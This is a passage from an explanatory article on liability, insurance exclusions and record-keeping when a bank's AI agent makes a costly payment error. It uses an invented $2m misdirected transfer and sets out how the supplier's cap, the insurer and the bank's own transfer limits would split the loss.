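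The EU has no separate law covering losses from an AI agent's mistakes. The AI Act doesn't deal with compensation between private parties, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. In the UK, strict product liability probably doesn't apply to pure software, though the Law Commission is reviewing this.

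Some suppliers may have their own regulatory duties. The FCA has warned technology firms that calling themselves a "provider" doesn't remove the need for authorisation, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). It is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). A supplier that needs a licence would answer directly to the regulator, but this wouldn't raise the liability cap in its contract with the bank.

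### The insurer

Insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI, but the best-known exclusions have limited relevance to banks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they apply to general liability policies and remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Those policies would not normally pay for a misdirected transfer even without the exclusions.

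An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is much more serious for a bank because it applies to the policies a bank would turn to after an agent's error, which cover professional mistakes ("errors and omissions") and claims against directors. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include an ordinary credit-scoring model as well as an agent. The insurer might try to refuse a claim over a bad report even if the analyst had used AI only to tidy its grammar.

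Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt AI exclusions or how courts will read them. Courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, which helps the policyholder. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover its mistakes, and some insurers may charge more for the risk instead of excluding it. Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for incidental use of AI and for ordinary negligence. A bank should do this before renewal, since it will have little bargaining power after a loss.

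In the invented case, the bank's policy has a broad exclusion and pays nothing. The supplier accepts that its software was at fault and pays up to its cap, leaving the bank with a loss of $1.7m:

$2,000,000 − $300,000 − $0 = $1,700,000

Small changes to the arrangement make a large difference:

| Arrangement | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $300,000 | Nothing | $1.7m |
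| The bank can't show that the supplier was at fault | Nothing | Nothing | $2m |
| Two such mistakes in a year, with one cap for the whole year | $300,000 | Nothing | $3.7m |
| The policy covers AI errors, and the bank bears the first $500,000 left after the supplier pays | $300,000 | $1.2m | $500,000 |
| The agent can send at most $250,000 without a confirmed recipient | $250,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

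The last arrangement is the safest, because even if the supplier refuses to pay, the bank loses $250,000 rather than $2m. The bank can also impose that limit itself, without needing a supplier or an insurer to agree. These figures exclude legal costs and any fine, and the FCA doesn't allow firms to insure against its fines.

Some companies are designing new ways to handle losses caused by agents. Fortune (2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source proposal from the start-up T54 that would adapt escrow and insurance to agents' transactions. In escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have met their conditions. Escrow would have helped with the $2m payment if the money could be released only after the builder confirmed its identity. For now, as T54's founder complains, finance can handle these losses only by passing liability back to a human.

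### Records that show care

After the loss, the bank has to explain its decisions to its client, its regulator, the supplier and perhaps a court. The law firm HSF Kramer expects UK firms to need evidence of how their senior managers took reasonable steps, and says that oversight has to continue after launch. For the $2m payment, the useful records would be these:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who decided that the agent could prepare payments of this size? | The statement of permitted use, with the owner's name and the date of approval |
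| Did the bank know how often the agent made mistakes? | Test results on the bank's own payments, including failures, for the version in use that day |
| Why did the agent choose the wrong company? | The audit log, with the client's instruction and the supplier file as they stood at the time |
| Could the employee have caught the error? | What the screen showed, how many payments the employee handled that day, and the share of planted errors that reviewers find |
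| Did managers respond to warnings? | Earlier errors and near misses, who heard about them, and what that person changed |
| Can the bank recover the money? | The supplier's contract and notices of updates, the insurance policy, and proof that the bank reported the loss promptly |

The bank should make these records as it goes along, because an explanation written after the loss is weak evidence of what managers knew before it. The bank also has to keep the records beyond the period for legal claims, which is six years for most contracts in England.

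Good records can also hurt a bank. Two Sigma's staff had identified the weaknesses in its models years before the firm fixed them, which strengthened the regulator's case. If the bank's file contains three reports of the agent confusing similar company names and no response to any of them, the client's lawyers will want to use those reports as evidence. Keeping no file would be worse, because the bank couldn't show that it had tested the agent. The only good protection is to act on the first report and record the change.
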